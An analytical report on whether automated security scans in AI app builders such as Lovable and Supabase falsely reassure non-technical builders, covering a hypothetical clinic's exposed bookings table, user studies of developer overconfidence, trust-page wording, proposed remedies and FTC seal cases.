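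On its own, a count of exposed apps can't show how well a scan works. Suppose that 1,000 apps have a fault that would expose private data when their builders first click "publish". The scan flags 800 of them. The builders of 700 fix the fault, and the other 100 publish despite the warning. The 200 apps that the scan missed also go live, so a survey finds 300 exposed apps. Suppose instead that only 300 apps had the fault and the scan missed them all. A survey would again find 300 exposed apps, although the scan prevented no exposures in this case and 700 in the first.

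| Illustrative case | Apps with the fault | Flagged and fixed | Published over a warning | Published after a clean result | Exposed apps a survey finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan catches 80% | 1,000 | 700 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Scan catches nothing | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Knowing the exposed apps' scan results would help, but it could also mislead. In the first case, 200 of the 300 exposed apps, or two thirds, had a clean result, even though the scan catches 80% of faults. The 700 apps that the scan helped to fix don't appear in the survey, because they no longer leak.

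Lovable is best placed to fill the gap. It ties scan results to versions of an app, so if a firm like Crissy Field gave it a list of exposed projects, Lovable could look up what each builder had seen when they published. It could also count the faults that builders fixed after a warning, which outsiders can't observe. But Lovable would have to publish figures that might embarrass it, and researchers would have to share their lists, which Red Access apparently declined to do.

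Those records could show that the clinic's builder got a clean result and published an exposed app the same afternoon, but not whether the builder had read the result, what they took it to mean, or whether they would have published regardless of it.

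## How people without security training read a clean result

When the clinic's builder opens Lovable's publishing dialog, the result of the automatic checks appears on one line. If the checks find problems, the builder can click the line to review them and start the advanced checks. Lovable's December 2026 guide to the dialog gives no next step for when the checks find no problems.

A clean result appears in the Security view only as "No issues found". Problems are much harder to miss. If an app on the built-in backend has unresolved critical findings, a second dialog opens when the builder clicks "Publish". A notice above the project chat shows the number of open critical findings, or of warnings if there are no critical ones. Each finding comes with a plain-language explanation headed "What could happen".

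Lovable explains in its November guide that a clean-result message means the last scan found nothing, and that "the scanner cannot catch every possible risk". The guide doesn't specify whether this caveat also appears on the screen. If it doesn't, builders would find it only by looking up a message that seems self-explanatory.

The message can also cover less than a builder would expect. When an app uses a package with a known vulnerability, Lovable reports a finding only if the vulnerability is critical. It also leaves out some critical vulnerabilities that it considers harmless or unlikely to be exploited. High- and medium-severity vulnerabilities appear only in a separate list of packages. The findings panel could therefore read "No issues found" while a card elsewhere in the same view counts several known issues.

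In November, another label, "Up to date", meant that a scan's results matched the current version of the app. The clinic's Quick scan could have this label while the Deep scan card showed "Not scanned yet". On a phone, "up to date" usually means that the latest security fixes are installed, so a builder could easily take the label to mean that the app is protected. By December, Lovable had put both groups of checks on one card, with a button that runs all out-of-date checks, including the advanced ones. This should help builders who open the Security view.

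While the Deep scan ran, its card showed phases such as "Reading through your code" and "Double-checking what we found". Double-checking findings can remove false alarms, but it can't find a fault the scan missed. A builder watching the card might think the scan was checking the whole app twice.

On some platforms, a clean result produces no message. The app builder Sticklight mentions security in its publishing dialog only if the latest scan found critical issues, so a user whose app has a lesser problem sees the same dialog as one whose app has no findings. Replit's Agent checks the files it changes for common insecure patterns while it builds, but Replit says the results don't appear as a separate report.

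### What Lovable tells builders, and who they are

In its June 2026 announcement, Lovable said solo builders did not need to know about row-level security (RLS) policies. It described the new security experience as "automatic, invisible where it should be", with a scanner that "actually earns your trust over time". In 2025, Andriushchenko had introduced Security Checker 2.0 as "Your Site's New Best Friend".

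The company also gives accurate warnings. It recommended a deep scan for apps like the clinic's in the same announcement, and the December guide says that builders remain responsible for their app's security and should consider a professional review if the app handles sensitive data. But the guide also advises builders to review their RLS policies often, and someone who believed the June announcement wouldn't know what to look for.

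Many builders probably lack security training. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which uses usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 and a May 2026 user survey, reports that 80% of the platform's builders are in "self-identified non-technical roles". The data is self-reported and unaudited, as The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* points out. Job titles are also an imperfect guide to training, because some founders and designers have programmed for years and many people in technical jobs have never written a database policy.

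Over half of the survey's respondents said they were building a business, and nearly two thirds of builders come from industries outside technology, including healthcare. A builder's mistaken belief that an app is secure can therefore affect many other people.

### The Trust center

In August 2026, Lovable introduced the Trust center, a public page on an app's own domain that lists security checks the app has passed (Lovable, 2026). Lovable meant the page for investors, IT teams reviewing software for their staff, and customers deciding whether to hand over their data. One heading in the announcement reads "This is not a certification", but a few lines later Lovable calls the page "a visible way to prove" that an app is "secure at the platform level".

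At launch, every newly published public app was to have the page. By November, Lovable had made it optional and off by default. The builder can't edit the results, which makes them more credible than a builder's own claims, but several of the statements on the page prove less than a customer might think.

| Statement on the trust page | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Record-level database protections are turned on" | Whether the policies let strangers in |
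| "A database access review completed for this version" | What the review found |
| "The latest dependency check found no known vulnerabilities" | Faults in the app's own code |
| "Aikido assessment results were synced" | Whether the results were good |
| "The app's HTTPS certificate is valid" | Who can query the database |

The first statement means that every table Lovable checked has RLS on. The clinic's `bookings` table would qualify even with an always-true rule. Lovable's automatic checks now look for such rules, but the trust page has no statement about them, so patients would learn less from the page than the builder could from the scan. Under the first statement, Lovable accurately explains that RLS "enables access rules for individual records", but this doesn't mean the rules are right. A patient deciding whether to enter a phone number would need to know a fair amount about databases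 to notice the difference.

The page shows only checks that pass. Lovable acknowledges that if one is missing, a reader can't tell whether the app failed it or Lovable never ran it. A patient would have to know the full list of possible checks to notice that one was missing.

A browser's padlock icon traditionally stands for the same certificate that appears on the trust page. The certificate lets the browser encrypt data travelling between the patient and the app, but it doesn't limit who can request that data. A stranger reading the clinic's bookings would also receive them over an encrypted connection. Taking the padlock to mean that the clinic keeps records private would be the same kind of mistake as reading the trust page that way. The website seals of 2014 allowed a similar mistake, since shops with severe faults could display them.

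### Three inferences from a clean result

A builder who concludes that the app is safe may have made as many as three separate inferences. Each is understandable, and each takes different knowledge to avoid.

To avoid taking "the scan ran" to mean "the app was checked", a builder has to know that a scan's coverage is limited. A security professional has a mental list of the parts that can go wrong in apps like the clinic's, such as access rules, server code, secret keys and payments, and can ask which of these the scan examined. A novice has no such list, and one line in a publishing dialog is too short to supply it.

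A clean result can justify some extra confidence, but it doesn't mean the remaining risk is close to zero. Professionals can't calculate that risk for the platforms' scans either, but they know that scanners are often weak at detecting access control faults, and they can check for one by trying to fetch another patient's booking. Most faults a novice has met, such as a broken button or an empty list, were visible on the screen, so an app that looks normal can seem safe even when its bookings table is exposed.

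A builder may take a clean result to mean that the app will still be safe after the next change. To avoid this mistake, the builder would have to know that an ordinary request can change who has access to data. "Let the receptionist see everyone's appointments" sounds like a request for a new screen, but the platform might carry it out by loosening an access policy. A builder who never looks at policies can't tell this from a layout change. Lovable offers some protection because it reruns its automatic checks before the app is next published. It usually doesn't rerun the advanced checks, so the builder may still be relying on a review of an older version.

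### Developers' judgments of their own code

The experiments that come closest to testing whether people make these inferences asked programmers to write code and then judge how secure it was.

The best-known study dates from 2022, when Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security-related programming tasks. Some could use an assistant based on an early OpenAI model. According to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the AI less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code.

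Most other experiments have not found that AI assistants make code less secure. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 students and found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs. Asare and colleagues tested 25 people and found that GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems and made no difference on the easier one.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), had 159 developers from the freelance site Upwork build a small web app where users could log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. It too found no significant difference in security between the groups, though more experienced programmers did write more secure code. The study didn't score whether the apps checked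 which user may see which records, so it doesn't show how well developers would have protected the clinic's bookings.

The finding about misplaced confidence has held up better, although AI may not be the cause. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to complete two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let an app count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told participants in advance that they would assess security.

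None of the programs that worked well enough to assess was fully secure. After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". They disagreed in only 11 of the 88 ratings, 8 for work done without Copilot and 3 with it. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on the ratings, and developers working without AI were also badly overconfident.

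Many of the faults were missing protections. For example, none of the programs for the encrypted connection checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, yet all of them worked. An always-true rule is similarly hard for the clinic's builder to notice, because the patients' page works without the protection. Professionals overlooked missing protections even though they knew that someone would assess their security, so a novice seems unlikely to notice them unaided.

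General programming experience may help less than one would hope. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) combined interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, and found that experience didn't reliably predict how well they handled security. This conflicts with the result from Jost and colleagues, but 15 people are too few to settle the matter.

Appearance may also influence developers more than any check does. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed people in software development about AI tools that suggest the next edit to their code. The 269 usable responses suggested that people often trusted an edit because it looked plausible, without explicitly checking its security. Waseem and colleagues, who are experienced builders, recall that attractive features in their own AI-built prototypes gave them the impression that a production-ready app was within reach.

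### When a review leaves something out

Mousavi and colleagues also ran a test closer to a security scan. They took the 38 Copilot conversations still available and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard. It added the missing check on the server's identity in 42% of cases and mentioned the check in nearly half of the rest.

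Copilot did worse on the Gmail task. It gave sensible advice about storing secret keys and access tokens but didn't mention three protections that all of those programs lacked. A developer reading the reply would have found several relevant recommendations and no sign that anything else was missing.

In automation research, an omission error is a failure to act because an automated aid raised no alert. Copilot's incomplete reviews could lead to such an error. But Mousavi and colleagues ran these reviews after the sessions and didn't show them to the developers, so nobody knows how many would have taken the lack of comment on the three protections as approval. A clean scan is a more extreme case for the clinic's builder, because it contains no recommendations that might prompt further questions.

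A warning doesn't always lead to a fix. One developer in the experiment did ask Copilot for a security review of a working program. Copilot recommended encrypted storage for credentials, which could have fixed one of the faults, but the developer finished the task without making the change.

### Studies of people who don't code

Researchers have asked less specific questions of people who are more like the clinic's builder. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software by describing it to an AI (54 each of non-developers, novices and professional developers). Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the median ratings.

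| Statement, paraphrased | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I trust the code even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

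Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference between the groups. Non-developers were about as aware as professionals that AI-written code can contain hidden problems, but they were more likely to get stuck when trying to deal with one. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only non-developers ever said they never checked it.

This weakens the usual assumption that builders are naive. The clinic's builder may well suspect that the app has faults, but someone who can't check the code has to rely on another source. Most respondents already asked the AI to find its own mistakes, and a built-in scan offers the same kind of help with an official-looking result. General wariness about AI might therefore make a clean result more persuasive, because it seems to address a worry the builder already had. Fawzy and colleagues didn't test this.

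The survey has other limits as evidence about scans. Its questions covered flaws in general, not security, and the answers were self-reported. Only 31.5% of the non-developers had used AI to make web or mobile apps. The difference between the groups also seems to depend on practice. Group membership no longer predicted how often people checked once the researchers accounted for how long they had used these tools and how much they coded with and without AI.

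Smaller studies have observed what non-developers do. Feldman and Anderson found that they could produce basic programs with AI but struggled to verify whether the code was correct, according to the review *Vibe Coding in Practice: Motivations, Challenges, and a Future Outlook* (2025). Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without formal training often couldn't reliably detect errors in AI-written code, even after an explicit warning. A caveat like the one in Lovable's guide may therefore be of limited help. The clinic's builder could believe the warning that the scanner can't catch every risk and still be unable to find the one it missed.

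### How far the evidence carries over

None of these studies showed builders a platform's scan result and asked what it meant. The claim that clean results falsely reassure builders is therefore an inference from related cases. Fawzy and colleagues write that no study had directly measured how the mismatch between confidence and code quality varies with experience in AI-assisted coding.

The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues is strong evidence that people overlook missing protections, because the researchers compared each developer's belief about the code's security with the faults in it. It is weaker evidence about how people read scan results, because the developers had written or accepted the code themselves, could read it, and had no scan result to consider. Someone who can't read the code should find a missing protection harder to notice, but might also be less willing to claim that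 the code is secure. Less experienced programmers in the experiment judged the security of their own code less accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Measuring false reassurance from scans requires a comparison like the one in Perry's experiment, between people who had the tool and people who didn't. If the clinic's builder was already sure that the bookings were private, a clean result may have changed nothing. Researchers could give builders the same exposed app, randomly show half of them "No issues found" and the other half no result, and then ask everyone whether a stranger could read the data. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much false reassurance the message caused. Platforms could run this test most easily, since they control what builders see on the screen and already have builders using their products.

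A clean result probably raises confidence at least a little, because it comes from the company whose product wrote the app and people without security training have few other ways to check the app. Any estimate of how much it does so, or for how many builders, is a guess for now.

### Builders who doubt the result or never read it

Some builders trust AI less when more is at stake. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a qualitative study of trust in vibe coding, found that people relied on AI freely for weekend projects and personal tools, while some advised against using it for passwords and sensitive data. Such people might give little weight to a clean result for a clinic's app. But people who comment on these risks may be more careful than the average builder.

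People who doubt that code is secure may still miss the flaws in it. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* summarises a 2025 study by Bahn and colleagues in which developers mistrusted the security of AI's work but rarely found problems in it.

Other builders may never read the result. Lovable's June announcement described people who know they should care about security but lack the expertise "or the patience" to handle it, and a single line in a publishing dialog is easy to skip. Lovable's dashboard for workspace administrators also accounts for projects that nobody has ever checked. A clean result can't mislead builders who never read it, or who publish despite a warning, even if their apps leak data.

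An organisation can also treat a scan as one condition among several. BlueStar's checklist for apps built with Lovable requires the Deep scan to show "zero dependency warnings" before an app goes live. Those warnings concern packages, so the clinic's app could meet this requirement even with an always-true rule on its bookings. But the checklist also has staff confirm that the app isn't storing customers' personal information and that someone in IT or operations knows it exists. The clinic's app would fail on personal information whatever the scan reported, and its builder could answer that question without knowing what a policy is.

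## What to say and do after a clean result

The best argument for a partial scan is that an app like the clinic's would otherwise probably get no check at all, so the scan needn't match a professional review. Even experts can leave simple faults in their databases. In 2024 an outside researcher found a misconfigured database behind one of Supabase's own apps, and the company fixed it by switching off visitors' access to the data. Supabase (2024) notes that its Security Advisor didn't exist when its developer published the app. A free scan that catches this kind of mistake in 15 seconds is useful to a builder who knows far less than a Supabase developer.

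A clean result may lead people to skip other precautions. Without the scan, the clinic's builder might have asked a friend who programs to look at the app, or left the reason for each visit out of the database. After seeing "No issues found," the builder might think neither is necessary.

### Exposures prevented and exposures added

A scan does more good than harm if the exposures it prevents outnumber the ones it adds because builders stopped looking. Four quantities decide this for apps that have a fault exposing private data:

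- *d* is the scan's detection rate for the fault.
- *c* is the share of builders who would have kept the data safe without a scan, through some other precaution.
- *r* is the share of the remaining builders who fix the fault when the scan reports it.
- *s* is the share of careful builders who drop their precaution after a clean result.

If the scan is equally likely to catch the fault whether or not the builder is careful, then for each faulty app:

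exposures prevented = *d* × (1 − *c*) × *r*

exposures added = (1 − *d*) × *c* × *s*

The table applies this to 1,000 faulty apps, using invented figures. In every row, 80% of the builders who need the warning act on it (*r*), and half of the careful builders relax after a clean result (*s*).

| Illustrative case | Exposed without a scan | Prevented | Added | Exposed with the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
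| Few careful builders (10%), scan catches 60% | 900 | 432 | 20 | 488 |
| Few careful builders (10%), fault outside coverage | 900 | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| Many careful builders (60%), scan catches 20% | 400 | 64 | 240 | 576 |

A partial scan helps most among people who wouldn't have checked anything themselves, because they have few precautions to give up. It can do net harm among people who would have checked well, such as an agency that builds apps for clients. If a fault is outside the scan's coverage, a clean result can't prevent any exposures and may cause some, because people may skip checks that would have found the fault. The same scan could therefore help the clinic if a table has RLS off, but harm it slightly if a policy gives every patient access.

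Nobody seems to have published any of the four quantities for access rules on these platforms. For the simplest faults, scans probably prevent more exposures than they add, because so few builders without training could find those faults alone. This conclusion rests on a judgment about *c*, and the case is much weaker for faults that the scans rarely catch.

The platform doesn't need to remove the scan to reduce the harm. It could lower *s* by changing what the builder reads.

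### A clean result that asks a question

For the clinic, a platform could replace "passed" or "No issues found" with something like this:

> The automatic checks found no problems in the version from 3 December, 14:10.
>
> They looked for tables without access rules, rules that let everyone in, and packages with known critical flaws.
>
> They did not read the app's own code or try to open one patient's booking as another patient.
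>
> Should one patient be able to see another patient's booking? **Yes / No / Not sure**

"Looked for" is safer than "confirmed that there are no" because a scan can miss a fault it checks for. The third sentence names a specific danger, which a builder can picture more easily than "the scanner cannot catch every possible risk". The date makes clear that the result doesn't cover later changes.

Answering the question requires information that the builder has but the scanner lacks. It mentions patients and bookings, so the builder can answer it without understanding a policy. The platform could write the question from the app's structure, because a `bookings` table with a `patient_id` column makes it fairly obvious whose privacy is at stake. The housing association's question would be whether every resident should see every notice.

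The builder's answer has to change what the platform does next, or the question is just another box to click. If the builder chooses "No", the platform can save that as the app's stated purpose, start the advanced checks, and test whether one patient can read another's booking. "Not sure" should trigger the same steps, because an app that is too private does less damage than one that leaks data.

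A chat assistant needs the same restraint. When a builder asks Lovable to review an app's security, the assistant checks the database and any public tools, then replies with what it found. The advanced checks run in the background, and the assistant explains their findings when they finish. A builder who reads a reassuring first reply and closes the chat has seen only part of the review. In that first reply, the assistant should say that the code review hasn't finished and that nobody has yet tried to read a booking from the wrong account. If the builder asks "Is it secure?", an accurate answer would be "I found no problems in the database settings, but I haven't tested whether patients can see each other's bookings."

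### Would anyone read it?

People may skip a caveat, or stop noticing one that appears every time they publish. Supabase's experience gives this objection some support. By July 2024, the company says, its dashboard had "copious warnings" for tables with RLS off, and owners received weekly emails listing security problems. In 2025 Supabase added a warning label to every such table and sent alerts when someone created one. UpGuard still found thousands of readable databases in September 2026.

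This is weak evidence about how well any particular warning works. UpGuard didn't report how many of the owners had received one, and many more databases might have been exposed without the warnings. But it suggests that a platform can't rely on telling people about a problem, even when the message is specific and correct.

Reading the caveat may not help much either, because people without training often can't find an error even after a warning. They need a way to check, and the suggested wording is meant to provide one by asking for an answer and leaving the checking to the platform.

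It should also appear rarely, so that the builder is less likely to click through it by habit. The platform could ask when the app first stores people's data, and again when a change lets more people read that data, rather than every time the builder republishes.

None of this shows that the wording works. A platform could test it by adding two groups to an experiment on false reassurance, one that sees a long caveat and one that sees the question. The platform should count how many people in each group fix the fault. It should also include sound apps like the noticeboard, because the question fails if it frightens people into locking residents out.

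### Remedies that need less judgment from the builder

Several other measures would protect the clinic even if its builder misread the scan.

| Remedy | What it can catch | Cost | Who gets it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with two accounts | One user reading or changing another's data | Some time and two invented users | Nobody |
| AI penetration test | Faults an attacker can trigger in the running app | Aikido charges a separate fee on Lovable | Nobody |
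| Block on publishing | Nothing new, but it enforces critical findings | Delays, including from false alarms | New Enterprise workspaces on Lovable |
| Safer database defaults | Tables that nobody meant to open | Features that fail until someone grants access | New Supabase projects |
| Professional review | Wrong policies and wrong assumptions about who needs access | A specialist's time | Nobody |

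The clinic could test the app with two accounts by creating two invented patients, Anna and Ben, and giving Anna a booking. Someone then has to query the database directly as Ben, because the page may hide rows that the database would return. The closest thing to a beginner's version of this test is a Supabase dashboard tool that lets the project's owner view data as a signed-out visitor or a particular user. If Anna's booking appears when the owner selects Ben, the access policy is wrong.

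In the same test, a signed-out visitor should see no bookings, and the receptionist should see all of them. The test would catch the always-true rule, the rule for any signed-in user, the forgotten draft policy and the backwards check, even if the tester doesn't know which one is causing the problem. It would miss a server function that ignores the policies, and it only checks reading, so it doesn't cover changes to Anna's booking.

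Supabase planned a test harness for 2026 that would help developers validate their policies. A platform could go further and run the whole test itself on a copy of the app, using invented patients. The builder would only need to answer the question above. This is probably the most cost-effective remedy here for the clinic, and it's odd that no platform discussed here documents it as a standard step before publishing.

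In Aikido's AI penetration test, agents try to break the running app's sign-in, permissions and API, and they confirm each problem with a real attack. Replit's comparable "Level 3" test examines the running app while a separate review covers its source code.

Confirming each finding removes most false alarms, but it doesn't show what the agents failed to try. A clean penetration test can therefore also give false reassurance, perhaps more than a clean scan does, because "we attacked it and couldn't get in" sounds more final than "No issues found". Replit tells builders that a scan isn't a complete security review, and that after they fix the severe findings in a large project, the next scan can find more. Only paying builders can use its source-code scans.

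**Blocking publication.** When a scan reports critical findings, Lovable opens a dialog that lets most builders publish anyway. A workspace administrator can block publication instead, and new Enterprise workspaces block it by default. This default protects companies, which are more likely to have someone who understands the finding. The clinic's builder would have to find the setting and turn it on.

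A block can't catch a fault that the scan missed, and it does nothing about a version that is already online. It also makes false alarms more harmful. Lovable gives each account ten free fixes, each available again 24 hours after use, but the workspace needs at least one credit to start any fix. A builder with no credits could get a correct warning from a free scan and be unable to use the repair button.

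**Safer defaults** take effect before any scan runs. Supabase says it changed its table grants in 2026 because people used to review each database change and turn on RLS themselves, but AI agents now create many tables without human review. Under the new default, a table that nobody configures can't be reached through the API. At the clinic, that oversight would break the booking page, which the builder would notice, instead of exposing patient data unnoticed.

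The protection depends on how somebody repairs the page. When a grant is missing, the database returns an error with a hint naming the missing permission, and Supabase expects AI agents to use the hint to fix the error. In Supabase's example, the hint is a command that lets signed-out visitors read the table. An agent that ran it on `bookings` without turning on RLS would recreate the original fault. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, RLS and the policies as one unit, and an agent that follows this advice avoids the problem. But the default doesn't check the policies, so an always-true policy still exposes every booking once the grant is in place.

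The new default also doesn't turn RLS on for tables that AI agents create through the API. In 2025, Supabase added a one-click setting that turns it on for every new table, however the table is made, but an owner has to know to use it.

Some of the 2026 defaults hide information without restricting access to it. In March, Supabase began blocking the older public key from fetching a full description of the database (Supabase, *Removing access to OpenAPI spec via the anon key*, 2026). This makes an exposed table harder to find, but it wouldn't have stopped UpGuard's researchers, who guessed that there would be a table called `users`.

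Researchers told Axios that some of the app-building tools Red Access examined made apps public unless the user changed the setting, and that search engines had indexed many of those apps. A private default would suit a sales team's internal dashboard, but it wouldn't help the clinic, whose patients have to reach the page.

**Professional review.** A reviewer can ask the clinic what the receptionist needs, and notice that nobody has thought about patients who share an email address. Cybernews reports that Crissy Field recommends an expert review of access permissions before an app handles confidential data. Crissy Field sells consulting, but its advice is sensible for medical details. Lovable gives similar advice. The time needed is hard to estimate in general, but IndiaNIC's four days of repairs to 41 tables give a rough idea for a large app. A clinic with three tables should need much less.

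Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Albergotti that the odds of getting it right when users connect directly to a database are "extremely low". He recommends having the app fetch data on the user's behalf. Supabase responds to criticism of this kind by saying that its approach puts the same authorization rules in the database instead of in server code. Both designs can be safe, but a missing rule in Supabase's design is easier for a stranger to find, because the same request works on thousands of sites.

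The easiest protection may be to collect less data. If the booking form has no field for the reason for the visit, a faulty policy can't expose it.

### Who should answer for a faulty policy

Suppliers say customers control their own settings. According to NVD, Lovable disputes the CVE for this reason. When Khan reported the faulty education app in 2026, a Lovable spokesperson said it was up to the developer to act on the scan's recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users*.

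Supabase says security is a shared responsibility, a common arrangement in cloud computing where the provider secures the service and customers secure what they build on it. Infobae reports that Supabase's security chief, Bil Harmer, repeated this argument after UpGuard's survey, saying that the company provides secure defaults and tools, customers decide how to configure their projects, and Supabase notifies affected customers when it detects a problem.

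This argument has some merit. A supplier can't know who should see the clinic's bookings, and a company that took full responsibility for every app would have to restrict what people could build. Albergotti, though critical of Lovable, points out that online services, rather than the makers of the tools behind them, have traditionally been liable for the services' security.

Critics reply that a company selling to people with no technical knowledge can't leave technical judgment to them. Masad of Replit made this case against Lovable in 2025, though he had an obvious commercial motive. Albergotti, who has no such stake, reaches a similar view. He thinks the vulnerability was a smaller mistake than telling customers their apps were secure while making them responsible for security. He suggests that platforms keep apps inside a "sandbox" that limits the possible damage, and that builders who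 take an app outside it to start a business accept the consequences.

Shared responsibility also works less well with three parties than with two. In 2024 Supabase justified it by saying that more control brings more opportunity for mistakes. That reasoning fits a developer who chose Postgres and wrote the policies. In the clinic's case, Supabase leaves the app's security to its customer, and Lovable leaves it to the builder. That makes the builder responsible despite having had the least control over the mistake, since Lovable's AI wrote the policy and the builder never saw it.

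It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party can know. The builder should be responsible for deciding who may see the bookings and for telling the platform. The platform should be responsible for writing policies that carry out that decision and for describing accurately what its scan checked. The suppliers are right that only the clinic knows what it wants, but that is a reason to expect a plain-language answer from the builder, not an audit of the SQL. If the platform never asked who may see the bookings, it has little basis for blaming the builder for not saying.

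### When a security check misleads: ControlScan

US law already has something to say about companies that overstate their security checks. In 2010 the FTC (2010), the federal agency that polices deceptive business practices, settled with ControlScan, a company that sold security and privacy seals for websites. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) sets out how far the seals went beyond the checks:

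- The "Business Background Reviewed" seal told shoppers that their personal information was safe with the site. In many cases ControlScan had verified only details such as the company's address, ownership and domain registration.
- A site could get the "Privacy Protected" seal by posting a privacy policy, with no review of what it did with people's data. A site that posted none could get "Privacy Reviewed" instead.
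- If a scan found an actual or potential severe fault, the site lost its claim to "Verified Secure" but could display "Registered Member", with a prize ribbon, indefinitely.
- Every seal displayed the current date, although ControlScan scanned some sites weekly and did no continuing review of others.

The settlement barred ControlScan from repeating these misrepresentations and required it to tell sites to take the seals down. The FTC suspended a $750,000 judgment because the company couldn't pay, and the founder gave up $102,000. Neither admitted breaking the law, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

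In its complaint, the FTC treated "Verified Secure" differently from the other seals. It objected to the seal's daily date stamp, since the scans were weekly, but left the seal out of the charge that ControlScan had failed to take reasonable steps to verify security. It didn't accuse ControlScan of running a scan that missed things. The case is therefore about claims that went beyond the checks, and gives little support to the idea that a partial scan is deceptive in itself.

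In 2014 the FTC brought a similar case against TRUSTe, which hadn't always done the annual reviews its privacy seals were supposed to involve. The company agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC said that seals "are persuasive to consumers", but this is a regulator's opinion, not an experimental result.

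Lovable's 2025 promise that sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" is the public statement of its that most resembles ControlScan's assurances to shoppers. A plain "No issues found" is much harder to call false, because it can be accurate about a narrow scan. The Trust center falls somewhere in between. It is aimed at an app's customers, as the old seals were, but its individual statements are narrow, and Lovable says the page isn't a certification. The FTC Act also covers misleading omissions and implied claims, so a literally true statement could still violate it. A regulator could ask, for example, whether "Record-level database protections are turned on" implies that the records are private.

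No regulator appears to have brought a public case against an app-building platform over its scans in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest dispute, a breach at the dating-advice app Tea exposed sensitive personal data, and critics alleged that the company had relied on AI-written code. Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) predicted that the FTC would probably stay out, while private litigants used the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices to strengthen their negligence claims. If patients brought similar claims over leaked bookings, they would sue the clinic first.
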